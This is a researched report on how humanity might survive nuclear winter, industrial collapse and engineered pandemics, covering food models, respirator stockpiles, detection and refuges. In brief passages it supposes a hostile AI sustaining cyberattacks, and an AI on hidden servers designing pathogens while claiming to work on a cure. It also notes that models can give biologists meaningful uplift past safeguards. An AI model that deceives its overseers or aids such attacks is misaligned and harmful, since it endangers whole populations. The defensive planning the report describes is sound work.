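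The National Academies' committee mostly declined to choose between the groups. It reviewed the research without running simulations and left out fallout, which its instructions excluded. It found that uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the food supply, and is greatest for the fires and for how ecosystems and people would respond. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. The National Academies asked researchers at the report's launch to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

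The largest war the committee proposed for future study involves 2,000 warheads. If soot rose in proportion to the number of explosions, that war would produce about 68 Tg of soot instead of 150, and less if many of the warheads hit missile silos instead of cities. But by Blouin and colleagues' estimates, 68 Tg would still destroy more than half of the world's crop calories.

Better answers may take a while. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces an October lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says that no US federal agency has started the research programme that the committee wanted. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

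In November 2026 Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, a collection of papers meant to bring this research to policymakers. It followed a June meeting that focused particularly on the Nordic countries. According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), some models discussed at the meeting project that the region's staple crops would fail almost completely in the first five years after a major war, and that fish catches would fall steeply. Participants discussed buying more icebreakers because ports normally free of ice could freeze. These projections also assume that a lot of soot reaches the stratosphere, so they can't help settle the dispute.

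### Making the food last

Rivers and colleagues asked whether the world could produce enough food in the 150 Tg case. Most of them work for ALLFED, as do many of the other researchers on resilient food. They used linear optimisation, a method that finds the best possible result within a set of limits, to plan what to grow, store and eat each month for ten years. The goal was to feed as many people as possible in the hungriest month. They ran it once for the whole world with trade, and once for each country with no food crossing its borders.

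The quickest remedy is to use existing food better. According to Jehn, stocks would last about three-quarters of a year. That isn't long enough to feed the world through a nuclear winter, but it can keep people alive until other food arrives. In the model, rationing means saving part of the stocks and early harvests for the coldest years. Farmers also slaughter most of their animals, and people dry, salt or can the meat.

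A lot of grain normally goes to animals and fuel. In the model, people start eating the biofuel crops after six months and the animal feed after twelve. Food waste drops immediately from about a quarter of production to less than a tenth because the researchers assume that prices triple.

None of this needs new technology, but it needs a government that people obey. Britain managed something similar in the Second World War, when farmers switched from livestock to staple crops and rationing improved the diets of the poorest, though it could still import food. The model's plan also relies on knowing the next ten years' harvests in advance. A real government wouldn't know how long the cold would last, and might ration too little at first or let people starve while it still had plenty of food in storage.

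### Moving crops to warmer places

Farmers could also change what they grow and where, depending on how cold it gets. In their relocation study, Blouin and colleagues favour planting more rice and maize in a mild nuclear winter, because these crops produce a lot of calories even though they normally need warmth, and converting large areas to cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed in a severe one. At 150 Tg, relocation could raise food production from about 15 to about 30 percent of normal. That could save billions of lives but wouldn't prevent widespread famine.

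Rivers and colleagues had been more cautious. They assumed that planting sugar beet, potatoes, rapeseed and wheat in the tropics would raise crop production in the coldest year from 11 percent of normal to 17 percent. The switch would take about ten months to have any effect, two to start planting and eight more to harvest. Tropical farmers would be growing unfamiliar crops, perhaps without their usual fertiliser. They could protect some plants from frost by covering them at night, but this would be a lot of work on a large farm.

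Seeds may be the tightest limit. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a study led by Penn State researchers, simulated maize production with damage from ultraviolet light and with farmers switching to faster-maturing varieties as temperatures fell. Mulhollem reports in *Simulating the unthinkable* that losses ranged from 7 to 80 percent, depending on the amount of soot. According to ScienceBlog, the faster varieties raised production by 10 percent in the recovery phase, but only if farmers could get the seeds. The team proposes that countries assemble kits in advance, with seeds and instructions suited to each region. These would be far cheaper than stockpiling years of food, though each kit would need replacing as its seeds aged.

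### What happened in the growth chambers

Until 2026, nobody had tested the models behind all of these crop estimates under nuclear-winter light. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) reported the first such test, in which they grew wheat, canola (a kind of rapeseed) and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter at a tropical site and a temperate one.

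In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20°C and roughly a tenth of full midday sunlight, wheat, potatoes and canola all grew well enough to be worth harvesting. Wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of today's global average. Potato and canola yields were comparable to their global averages.

In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the models had not predicted. The researchers picked the grain by hand and still got the equivalent of 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. The dim light probably caused the collapse, since wheat in a brighter chamber didn't collapse. Canola stayed upright and yielded about as much in the dimmer chamber as in the brighter one.

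The experiment's yields are weak evidence about how much food the tropics could produce. The tropical wheat results come from six pots, three with plenty of water and three with too little, and the potato and canola results come from one pot each. Extrapolating from a pot to a hectare is risky even in normal conditions, and plants in a chamber don't face storms or pests. The collapsed stems are more informative, because even a small experiment can reveal a kind of failure that a model doesn't include.

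Existing models may therefore overestimate cereal harvests in temperate countries. That would be a serious problem for a temperate country that can't import food and is relying on its own wheat, but it would matter less for the global total, since most crops in a severe nuclear winter would come from the tropics. The result also strengthens the case for rapeseed, which was already the relocation study's choice for the coldest scenario.

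### Seaweed, greenhouses and factory food

Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and farmers grow it on ropes in the sea. Rivers and colleagues assumed that workers could start building new farms within a month. To supply close to 10 percent of the world's calories from seaweed, workers would have to build 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, which would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope. Factories made about 220 tonnes a day in 2016. There is enough plastic for the rope, but there are too few machines to twist it.

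Rivers and colleagues cite the South China Sea as evidence that seaweed farming can grow fast. The farmed area there rose from 0.13 to 1,500 hectares between 2000 and 2011. But their plan would require adding about 1,500 hectares every ten minutes. Drying the harvest would also be difficult in cold, damp weather. Even with unlimited seaweed, people could get only about a tenth of their calories from it, because it's hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine.

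Greenhouses could be as simple as plastic sheets over a frame. They would warm the air and soil so that farmers could grow crops in places that had become too cold, though the plastic blocks some light. The model requires 190 million hectares of them, about the area of Mexico. An earlier estimate was that 250 million hectares could technically be built in three years. At that pace, building 190 million hectares would take more than two years, and many people would starve before the last greenhouses were ready. Greenhouse food also costs more than food from open fields, so the hungriest people might be unable to buy it.

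Two other foods don't depend on farming. One is sugar made from wood fibre. Wood and straw are largely cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest, but enzymes can break it into ordinary sugar. Paper mills already turn wood into pulp, so engineers could convert them instead of building new factories. The sugar would provide energy but no protein, and countries with few mills would have little to convert.

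The other is protein from bacteria that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Factories grow the bacteria in tanks with oxygen and nutrients, then dry them into a powder. Weather doesn't affect production, but it requires gas, electricity and specialised equipment, and most of the factories needed haven't been built. Both foods are complex to make and need a lot of money up front, which could put them out of reach of poor countries. Rivers and colleagues want pilot projects now, so that engineers learn how to convert mills and build the tanks quickly before a catastrophe happens.

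These factory foods would help most outside the tropics, where the ground would freeze. Seaweed, greenhouses and relocated crops would feed more people in tropical countries. For some countries, all of these measures would come too late. Nigeria, for example, has small food stocks and a late growing season, so without trade many people there would starve in the first six months.

### With trade and without it

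In the model, if trade stopped and nobody adapted, 15 percent of the world's people could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, but only if everyone else got nothing. The results improve as people adapt.

| Adaptations in the 150 Tg case | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and some feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, and people eat before animals and biofuel plants get any grain | 51% | 69% |
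| Also cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses, wood sugar and gas-fed protein | 68% | 109% |

New foods would feed another 17 percent of people without trade and another 40 percent with it, because countries with long coasts or warm fields could export what they don't need. With both, the world would have slightly more than enough food for everyone. Rivers and colleagues found that stopping trade would leave 6 percent of people without enough food even if production stayed as it was in 2020.

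The model leaves out continuing war, food riots, hoarding and the loss of electricity, and Rivers and colleagues say its results are probably an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine. The last row of the table also assumes that governments or donors have already spent $30 million to $300 million on research, pilot projects and plans.

Trade might be the hardest part to preserve. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used data on real trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans to model the effects of different amounts of soot. They assumed that each of a country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest. With 37 Tg of soot, from a major war between India and Pakistan, most countries lost between half and all of their imports. With 150 Tg, most lost almost all of them.

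The damage is so severe because the biggest exporters include cold northern countries. Canada, Russia and the United States would lose much of their wheat, leaving Australia as the only major exporter. If Australia then stopped exporting, the world's wheat trade would effectively end.

This model is too optimistic in assuming that countries would cut exports only in proportion to their harvests. A government facing famine would probably keep most of its food at home. Countries banned food exports during much smaller shocks in 2007–2008, 2020 and 2022. The model also leaves out the possibility that countries could find new suppliers or sell new foods, which makes its results too pessimistic in that respect. An agreement signed before the war might help, but Jehn reports that researchers have no clear ideas for how to keep trade going afterward.

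### If the power stays off

Food production could also fail without a loss of sunlight if the world lost electricity and industry. Jehn and colleagues compared this scenario with nuclear winter. A coordinated cyberattack might cause it, perhaps with AI's help, but the attacker would have to shut down industry on several continents and keep it down, which is much harder than causing a blackout in one region.

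In the first days, the problem would be getting food to people, because cities would have food nearby but no refrigeration, electronic payments or working fuel pumps. Harvests would fall later. The study that Jehn and colleagues drew on assumes that farmers use up their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides in the first year and have none after that. A cyberattack might leave the machines intact, so farms could lose fairly little if engineers restored power within a few months. A hostile AI that kept attacking would be much more dangerous, since repairs might not last.

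If the supplies ran out, production could fall by up to 70 percent, according to studies that Jehn reviews. Rich countries would lose the most because their farms rely most on fertiliser and machines. Most countries would lose a quarter to a half of their food imports, compared with half or more in a 37 Tg nuclear winter with similar wheat losses. Trade would suffer less because the losses would be spread more evenly across countries, so no single group of exporters would stop selling.

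Farmers would then have to rely on older methods. Manure and crops that fix nitrogen, such as beans and clover, could replace some of the fertiliser. Animals and people would have to replace tractors, but the animals would need feed. Local seed would become more important because hybrid varieties depend on specialised suppliers. Many city residents would have to move to farms and learn the work.

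Several of the best foods for a nuclear winter would be useless if industry failed, because gas-fed protein and wood sugar need electricity, and seaweed farms and greenhouses need plastic from factories. Crops could stay where they are, though, since the weather would be normal. A country that prepared for only one of these disasters could be badly unprepared for the other, but food stocks and seeds would help in both.

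A large nuclear war might reduce sunlight and disable industry at the same time. In the trade model, many countries then lost 70 to 100 percent of their food imports. In one simulation, farmers without industry expanded their fields during a nuclear winter and eventually grew enough wheat to meet 80 percent of the world's calorie needs. But working animals ate a quarter of the wheat, and without trade much of the rest could not reach the people who needed it, so it could meet only 30 percent of human needs. The ground could also freeze deep enough to disrupt drinking-water supplies across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

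### What governments have planned

Governments have studied this problem more than they have prepared for it. Participants in the Stockholm workshop thought that national preparations fell far short of what the risk called for. Robock and colleagues say that the US defence agency that models nuclear attacks looks mainly at blast and some fallout, and doesn't count the effects on climate or food.

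Politics explains part of this. Some nuclear strategists argue that too much attention to humanitarian harm could weaken deterrence by suggesting that the United States would never use its weapons. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the UN's new study, and the United States abstained. Countries without nuclear weapons worry instead that preparing for a nuclear winter could look like accepting one. Jehn replies, in a May series from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), that these countries can't decide whether anyone uses the weapons, so there is nothing wrong with preparing to live through the consequences.

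Rivers and colleagues want response plans like the existing ones for tsunamis and nuclear power plant accidents. Some of the most useful steps would be legal. In the model, prioritising food for people over animal feed and biofuel raises the share of people fed without trade from 37 to 51 percent, but farmers and fuel companies might not switch quickly enough unless a law required it. A plan could also specify who gets rationed food, which mills to convert and where to keep seeds. Planning would be much cheaper than storing years of food for everyone, but an unpractised plan might fail in the first month.

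### Famine and extinction

Even the worst of these results is far from extinction. Food for 15 percent of the world's people would feed about 1.2 billion. Food production would have to fall to about a millionth of what people need today for starvation alone to reduce the population to 8,000.

The total is a little misleading because survival also depends on how people share the food. If a country had 15 percent of what it needed and divided it equally, everyone would get about 315 kilocalories a day and die. The 15 percent figure assumes that some people get full rations while the rest get nothing, a horrifying policy that would be hard to enforce. For famine to cause extinction, though, sharing or fighting would have to use up the food in every country, including those with plenty. Rivers and colleagues expect Australia and Argentina to grow more than their own people need even in the 150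 Tg case.

Toon and Robock take the danger of extinction more seriously. Their book *Earth in Flames* compares nuclear war with the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That impact wiped out about 75 percent of known species, but Toon acknowledges that it was more extreme than a nuclear winter. Unlike the dinosaurs, people can also store grain and plant potatoes nearer the equator. Toon's lecture announcement says that deaths from the environmental damage and social breakdown together could approach the population of the planet, which would still leave some survivors.

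Collapse is a much more realistic danger. If billions of people starved within a few years, few governments would remain in control, and the survivors might lose the industry that could have fed them.

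## Keeping essential workers alive and working in an engineered pandemic

A pandemic could stop the same industry without damaging any machines. Power stations, waterworks and food plants all need people on site, and those people might be ill, in quarantine, looking after relatives or too frightened to come in. If too many stayed away, even a family isolating safely at home would lose electricity and water, and eventually food and medicine.

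*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence of how epidemics disrupt essential work. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12 percent nationally and by up to 25 percent in the worst-hit districts. Relatively few people caught the disease, but many were afraid to work in the fields. Covid-19 was far less deadly but spread much further. A third of US water utilities ran short of staff, and meat processing dropped by 40 percent at its worst because workers in the plants stand close together and have to shout over the noise.

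The country coped with all this, but a disease as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as measles would be much harder to manage. One infected operator in a power company's control room can send a whole shift into quarantine, so the company could run out of operators within weeks. Failures also make each other worse. People without running water can't easily wash or stay at home, so more of them fall ill, leaving fewer to repair the water supply.

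### How many people would have to keep going out

In 2020 the US government defined essential industries so broadly that they employed 49 to 62 million people, according to Brookings' *How to protect essential workers during COVID-19* (2020). *The four pillars*, a plan for surviving the worst pandemics, estimates that just keeping society from collapsing would take fewer workers, between 12 and 45 million. Mulhall and colleagues show how to derive figures near both ends of that range.

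The high estimate is 45 million workers, which includes all 28 million essential farm and health workers and about two-fifths of the workers in other industries, services and the armed forces. Those shares come from Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific, which reviewed critical infrastructure job by job.

The low estimate is 14 million workers. It assumes that restaurants and shops close, that drivers bring food to people's homes, and that hospitals postpone all care that can wait. It includes 5.7 million food and farm workers, all 110,000 water workers, half of those in energy and telecommunications, and a fifth of those in health care. Health care accounts for almost half of the gap between the two estimates, since the high estimate includes 17 million health workers and the low one 3.3 million.

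No country has tried to run on a quarter of its essential workers, so the low figure is a guess about what people could do without. It also covers only the first three months. After that, factories would have to start making spare parts and chemicals again, and more people would have to leave home.

### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie set out the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview where he also discussed deterring an AI attacker. The first pillar is respirators for people who must go out. The second is biohardening, which means making buildings hard for pathogens to enter or survive in. The third is detection, and the fourth is medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are meant to allow time for the fourth.

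The plan doesn't require predicting which disease will come, because any pathogen has to enter the body to do harm. The easiest way in is through the lungs, because people can't stop breathing and the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. *The four pillars* estimates that the first three pillars could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

The best-known outside study is *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), by Patel, Milton and colleagues at RAND. They considered three attacks on the United States: a deadly disease that spreads fast, one that spreads before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists in the environment. They judged physical defences plausible against all three, but they assumed a quick, competent government and a mostly compliant public because they wanted to know whether the equipment could work at all. Open Philanthropy,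 where Snyder-Beattie ran the biosecurity programme, also helped to pay for the study, although RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

### Which mask, and how many

A mask's protection factor is the number by which it divides the particles a person breathes in, so a mask with a factor of 100 lets through 1 percent. *The four pillars* compares five kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
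|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents |
| Disposable N95 | 10 to 100 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents |
| Elastomeric respirator (reusable rubber or silicone mask with filters) | 100 to over 1,000 | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents |
| Powered respirator (a fan supplies filtered air) | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 |

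The elastomeric respirator is the plan's preferred option. Over six months, it costs no more than a supply of N95s and protects roughly ten times as well. Its filters last the full six months in clean air.

If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks with a factor of 100, one hundredth of the particles get out and one hundredth of those get in, for a combined factor of 10,000. *The four pillars* estimates that even someone with measles can't infect more than about one person every four minutes in a typical workplace. The two masks would increase those four minutes to 40,000, or nearly four weeks of continuous contact.

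That works only if the masks also filter the air people breathe out. Some elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases it unfiltered, which reduces the combined factor to 100. The four minutes then become less than seven hours, which is shorter than a normal shift. Taking masks off is just as serious because, by the same arithmetic, four minutes together without masks are as dangerous as four weeks with them. Workers who eat lunch together could therefore lose the benefit of a month of wearing masks.

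Fit matters as much as the filter. Snyder-Beattie says the model he demonstrated fits about 90 percent of faces without training, though beards are a problem. A 2018 report from the US National Academies found reusable respirators effective for health workers but listed comfort, cleaning, training and storage as problems to solve (Infection Control Today, *Reusable Respirators are an Effective Option for Protecting Healthcare Personnel*, 2018). Moisture collects inside the mask, and it is hard to talk through, which would be a handicap in a control room. Snyder-Beattie wants tests of how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours. When he gave the interview, he had not yet worn one for a full working week.

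The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection* argues that nobody could check the fit of every essential worker's mask during a pandemic. It argues for powered respirators instead, which don't rely on a tight seal. They would be safer but much more expensive, costing between $16 billion and $68 billion for 27 million workers.

Forty million elastomeric respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that mass production could bring the price down to $10, or $400 million in total. It is less clear how often a government would have to replace them. He puts their shelf life at 20 years, while *The four pillars* says more than 10 in one place and mentions in a note that the usual recommendation is about 5. At $50 a mask, the stockpile would cost $100 million a year if the masks lasted 20 years and $400 million a year if they lasted 5, both of which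 are small amounts for a national defence programme.

### What is in the stockpiles

The United States has run short of respirators and masks before. Its national stockpile sent out more than 85 million N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the National Academies. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile held 12 million respirators and 30 million surgical masks, while health workers needed about 300 million in total, as Akpan (2020) reported in National Geographic. By 2022 it had about 540 million N95s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, 50 million essential workers using one a day would use them up in less than eleven days.

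Reusable masks are much scarcer. Mulhall and colleagues used a Monte Carlo model to compare supply with need in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Their central estimates are below.

| | Elastomeric, powered or military respirators |
|---|---|
| Needed by 27 million vital workers | 33 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million |
| In those stockpiles, shops, warehouses and private workplaces | 7.1 million |

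Estimates of the need range from 16 to 65 million, but even the lowest is above the highest estimate of supply, 12 million. *The four pillars* reports that two federal departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024. Even if the model's supply estimate omits all of these, the total would still be less than a third of the need.

Private employers own about 4.8 million of the 7.1 million respirators, which they bought to protect workers from hazards such as dust and fumes. A government that knew where these respirators were could get some to power stations and waterworks within days. Factories that make respirators are in a better position than most. The national stockpile could probably supply the 270,000 or so that they and the services they depend on would need.

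The gap remained in 2026. A non-profit called ProEquip was trying to build a stockpile for essential workers in the United States, and its funders were looking for people to do the same in other countries.

### When the surroundings are contaminated

A mask protects people only while they wear it. If a disease spreads from person to person, they can safely take it off at home as long as nobody there is infected. They couldn't do that if the pathogen were in the soil, dust and air outside.

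Mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life, are the main reason to worry about this. Immune systems evolved to recognise molecules of the usual form, so they might not notice the mirror versions or be able to break them down. People would be living as if they had been born without a working immune system. Animals and plants would have the same weakness, and infected ones could keep spreading the bacteria.

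Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and most of the scientists who once hoped to make one now oppose doing so. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10 percent but no higher than 80 percent. Antibiotics would be of limited use because people would have to take them every day for life, and he estimates that all US production, including what farms use, would cover only about a tenth of the population.

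Masks would cut exposure by a factor of 100 here, rather than 10,000, because the source isn't wearing one. Nights matter even more. Someone who wore a factor-100 mask for sixteen hours a day and slept unprotected for eight would still breathe in about a third as many bacteria as someone with no mask. If the bedroom air were 30 times cleaner than the air outside, that would fall to about 2 percent, and if it were 1,000 times cleaner, to 0.7 percent, nearly all of it breathed in through the mask.

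There are several ways to clean the air indoors:

- **Glycol vapour.** Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol, which theatres use in fog machines, dry out germs and damage their membranes. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that they cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie calls that close to a best case and expects about 30 in a real building, because fresh air carries the vapour away. He considers it extremely safe, but wants more research on breathing it for long periods.
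- **Ultraviolet light.** Ultraviolet lamps kill germs in the air and on surfaces. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* calls far-UVC, a type that researchers hope to use safely in occupied rooms, a promising technology. But few buildings have it, and Snyder-Beattie doubts that anyone could install it everywhere within two years.
- **Filtered air under pressure.** A fan pushes air into the room through a fine filter. The pressure inside is then slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through the cracks instead of in.

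The supply of glycol is uncertain too. *The four pillars* estimates that US production of triethylene glycol could treat between 3 billion and 180 billion cubic metres of indoor space year-round. American buildings contain about 90 billion cubic metres, so there could be enough for anywhere from a thirtieth of that space to twice the total. The amount needed depends on how strong the vapour has to be and how draughty the buildings are.

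Filtration has the best record. David Vetter, a boy born without a working immune system, lived for twelve years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. Laboratories keep mice with no immune defences in rooms made of little more than plastic sheeting and filters. These mice cost about $300 each, compared with $30 for ordinary ones. Protecting whole populations this way is hard. The shelters in Finland and Switzerland can keep out biological agents, but they have room for only about 0.2 percent of the world's people.

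The hope is therefore that people could build clean rooms out of what they already have. About 60 percent of American houses have a heating fan strong enough to push air through a fine filter, and household insulation contains the kind of glass fibre that such filters use. Most of this has not been tested in practice. Colleagues of Snyder-Beattie who tried sealing a room with tape and towels reduced the particles that are hardest to filter by a factor of about 30. They aim to write a guide that would let untrained households reach a factor of 1,000 and maintain it for a week. The fans would also need electricity day and night, so the people indoors would still depend on the workers outside.

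Workplaces need clean air in an ordinary pandemic as well. Patel and colleagues recommend respirators and enough equipment to clean a roomful of air 2.5 times an hour. Mulhall and colleagues think a safe workplace would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as the best current standard requires, because that standard was written for diseases like Covid-19.

### Noticing a silent disease

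People won't wear their masks if they don't know that a disease is spreading. HIV takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms and circulated for decades before doctors identified it. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone felt ill.

Metagenomic sequencing could detect such a disease even if no one knew what to look for. Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a nasal swab, and software searches for sequences that are new or becoming more common. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, tests wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States and has swabbed volunteers' noses in Boston. In one Missouri city it found influenza C, which doctors seldom test for, at about the same level as influenza A.

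*The four pillars* aims to detect any new disease by the time it has infected 0.1 percent of people. If cases kept doubling every three days from then on, everyone would be infected after about ten doublings, or thirty days. Growth would slow as fewer people were left to infect, and one reader of the plan who allowed for this found that about half the population would have caught the disease after a month.

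In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected the Observatory to be able to detect a disease at about 1 percent by the end of that year, which he admitted was late. Waiting until then would use up ten of the thirty days. Detecting a disease at a tenth of that level takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, so each extra ten days of warning takes roughly ten times as much as the last. Patel and colleagues propose reading 145 billion fragments of genetic material a day in wastewater from ten major airports, and another 16 million from the noses of 10,000 volunteers.

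A warning also has to persuade people to act. The same reader asked how many would take drastic action over something strange growing in the sewage while everyone felt fine. Neither the plan nor the replies to it include an answer. Governments could easily spend much of the month arguing about what the signal meant.

### Waiting for a cure

Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year to develop. An international effort aims to cut that to 100 days for the next pandemic, but Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population in six weeks. Even a vaccine developed that fast would arrive too late for people with no other protection.

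Developing a vaccine might also take much longer than 100 days. Researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine for forty years, and vaccines against bacteria are generally harder to make than vaccines against viruses. Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about the long run. Anything that reproduces needs delicate molecular machinery, and he suspects that chemists could always find a molecule that jams it, as antibiotics already do with many bacteria. This "wrench hypothesis", as he calls it, is unproven, and nobody has yet produced a new drug of this kind within weeks.

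### Where the plan could fail

The most obvious objection is that many people refused to wear masks during Covid-19, or wore them under their noses. Snyder-Beattie replies that people would behave differently if infection usually meant death. He thinks Covid-19 was dangerous because it was deadly enough to kill millions but not frightening enough to make everyone careful. His reply is plausible for a disease that kills quickly, but much less convincing for one that causes no symptoms for months.

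Families are a harder problem, because a worker with a good mask can still catch the disease from a child at home, or stay home to look after one. Snyder-Beattie suggests that power-station staff might live at the plant, and Mulhall and colleagues also recommend planning for housing on site. That would protect control-room staff, but some parents would refuse to leave their children for months. Giving masks to the whole household would help. Snyder-Beattie would ideally like everyone to have one, which he estimates would cost $50 billion to $100 billion worldwide.

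The masks also have to arrive in time. *The four pillars* proposes getting them to critical workers within 24 hours. One reader doubted that the US emergency agency could do this when every region needed help at once. Another reader answered that the military's logistics agency already delivers supplies after disasters. Nobody said whether the $500 million budget for 30 million masks included delivery. Handing out the masks beforehand would avoid the problem, although some people would lose theirs.

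Snyder-Beattie concedes that the plan would work poorly if a nuclear war or a cyberattack happened at the same time. The plan also assumes that someone stops the attacker after the first release. He thinks this assumption is reasonable for a terrorist or a government, but less so for an AI running on hidden servers, which might design the next disease while claiming to work on a cure.

Mirror bacteria could destroy crops as well as infect people. Snyder-Beattie's team estimated that even if every crop died and none ever grew again, the United States could feed itself for 500 years on protein from gas-eating bacteria. This would take about 15 percent of the country's natural gas, 6 percent of its electricity and perhaps $500 billion of new factories. Existing food would last about 18 months while workers built the factories in masks or sealed suits.

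### How much AI helps an attacker

Experts have become more worried about AI helping attackers, mainly those who already have some training. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, said in an interview recorded in January (Wiblin, 2026) that most studies have found little evidence that AI meaningfully helps complete beginners. The evidence is stronger for people with doctorates in biology. In Anthropic's tests, one model gave them little help, a later one gave them meaningful help, and a third brought them close to the limit the company had set in advance as critical.

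For years, the main reassurance about engineered pandemics was that laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that textbooks can't teach. The Virology Capabilities Test measures part of that knowledge with questions about why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, teams of experts about 40 percent, and the best AI model in early 2025 about 45 percent. The test can't measure manual skill or the ability to obtain materials, so a high score doesn't mean that an AI could guide anyone through a whole project. But models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and the reassurance is now much weaker.

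Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent and expected it to rise. If it stayed at that level for ten years, the chance of at least one such pandemic in that time would be 10 to 18 percent. Most would fall far short of causing extinction. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 percent within our lifetimes. Moulange considers mirror organisms an extinction-level danger. Experts have generally thought they are at least ten years away, but some leading biologists worry that AI could bring them sooner.

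AI companies have improved the safeguards meant to make their models refuse dangerous requests, and professional testers now need hours rather than minutes to get past them. Safeguards on models that anyone can download are still fragile, and most specialised biology tools are already public. Moulange therefore has more confidence in better defences, including vaccines that cover whole families of viruses, and broadly supports the four pillars.

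AI could help defenders too, but Snyder-Beattie thinks it will help attackers sooner. Designing a pathogen is mostly a matter of information, which AI handles well, while protecting a country takes millions of physical masks and filters. Even a trustworthy AI smarter than the attacker's could not produce those overnight.

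## Whether isolated groups could outlast a catastrophe

If masks and clean rooms failed and a disease reached every connected country, humanity could still survive through people who were never exposed to it. The main proposals are underground refuges, islands, submarines and shelters with filtered air. No refuge has faced a catastrophe that threatened the species, but people have lived in similar isolation, sometimes for years.

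### Life in an underground refuge

Jebari's refuge would hold about 150 people, roughly the number of stable relationships the anthropologist Robin Dunbar thinks one person can maintain. They would live in an old mine, a cave or a disused shelter, far from cities and military bases. Supplies would have to last at least a few decades, so the occupants would grow some of their food under lamps and keep fish in tanks. Diesel couldn't run the lamps for that long, so Jebari suggests a small nuclear reactor, such as a Toshiba design meant to run for 30 years without refuelling.

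Storing everything in advance would be impractical. Harper (2016), in an article on life support for lunar settlements, estimates that one person needs at least 15 kilograms of air, food and water a day. For 150 people over 30 years, that comes to about 25,000 tonnes. A refuge on Earth could take its air and water from outside, but its filters and pumps would have to keep working without new parts.

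Jebari bases the estimated cost of a refuge on an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor, carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Jebari allows that a refuge might cost ten times as much, which would be about $130 million per person.

Nobody would have to live there permanently. The government would draft occupants by lottery, as it does jurors, and replace them every year or so. A small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners would work alongside them. New arrivals would first spend at least a few weeks in quarantine.

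The yearly change of crew is a serious weakness. A few weeks of quarantine would catch measles but not a disease that, like HIV, causes no symptoms for years. If such a disease spread for six months before anyone noticed, there would be about an even chance that a new crew had entered during that time. Several refuges could reduce this risk by changing crews in different months. If four refuges spaced their crew changes evenly through the year, six months of unnoticed spread would expose only two of them.

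The occupants might also open the doors too early, perhaps to look for their families. Jebari suggests a temporary lock that closes automatically after a warning sign such as a stock market crash, or a rule that the doors open only if most occupants agree. The lock could trap people underground during an ordinary financial crisis. Jebari admits too little is known about how people would behave, and wants to learn from the first few crews.

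### How many people it takes

Hanson and Matheny both assume that 100 people could restart the species, and Hanson bases this on genetic estimates of founding populations. Jebari puts the minimum at 80, citing a genetic study of the first people to settle the Americas.

These figures are easy to mistake for headcounts because geneticists usually estimate a population's effective size. This is the size of an idealised group that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. The idealised group has equal numbers of men and women, and only random differences in how many children they have. Real groups are normally larger because they include children, old people and adults who never become parents. Eighty effective founders could have been a band of several hundred.

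The founder studies also cover only groups that succeeded, because any bands of eighty that died out left no descendants to test. The studies show that a group this small can found a large population, but not how often it would.

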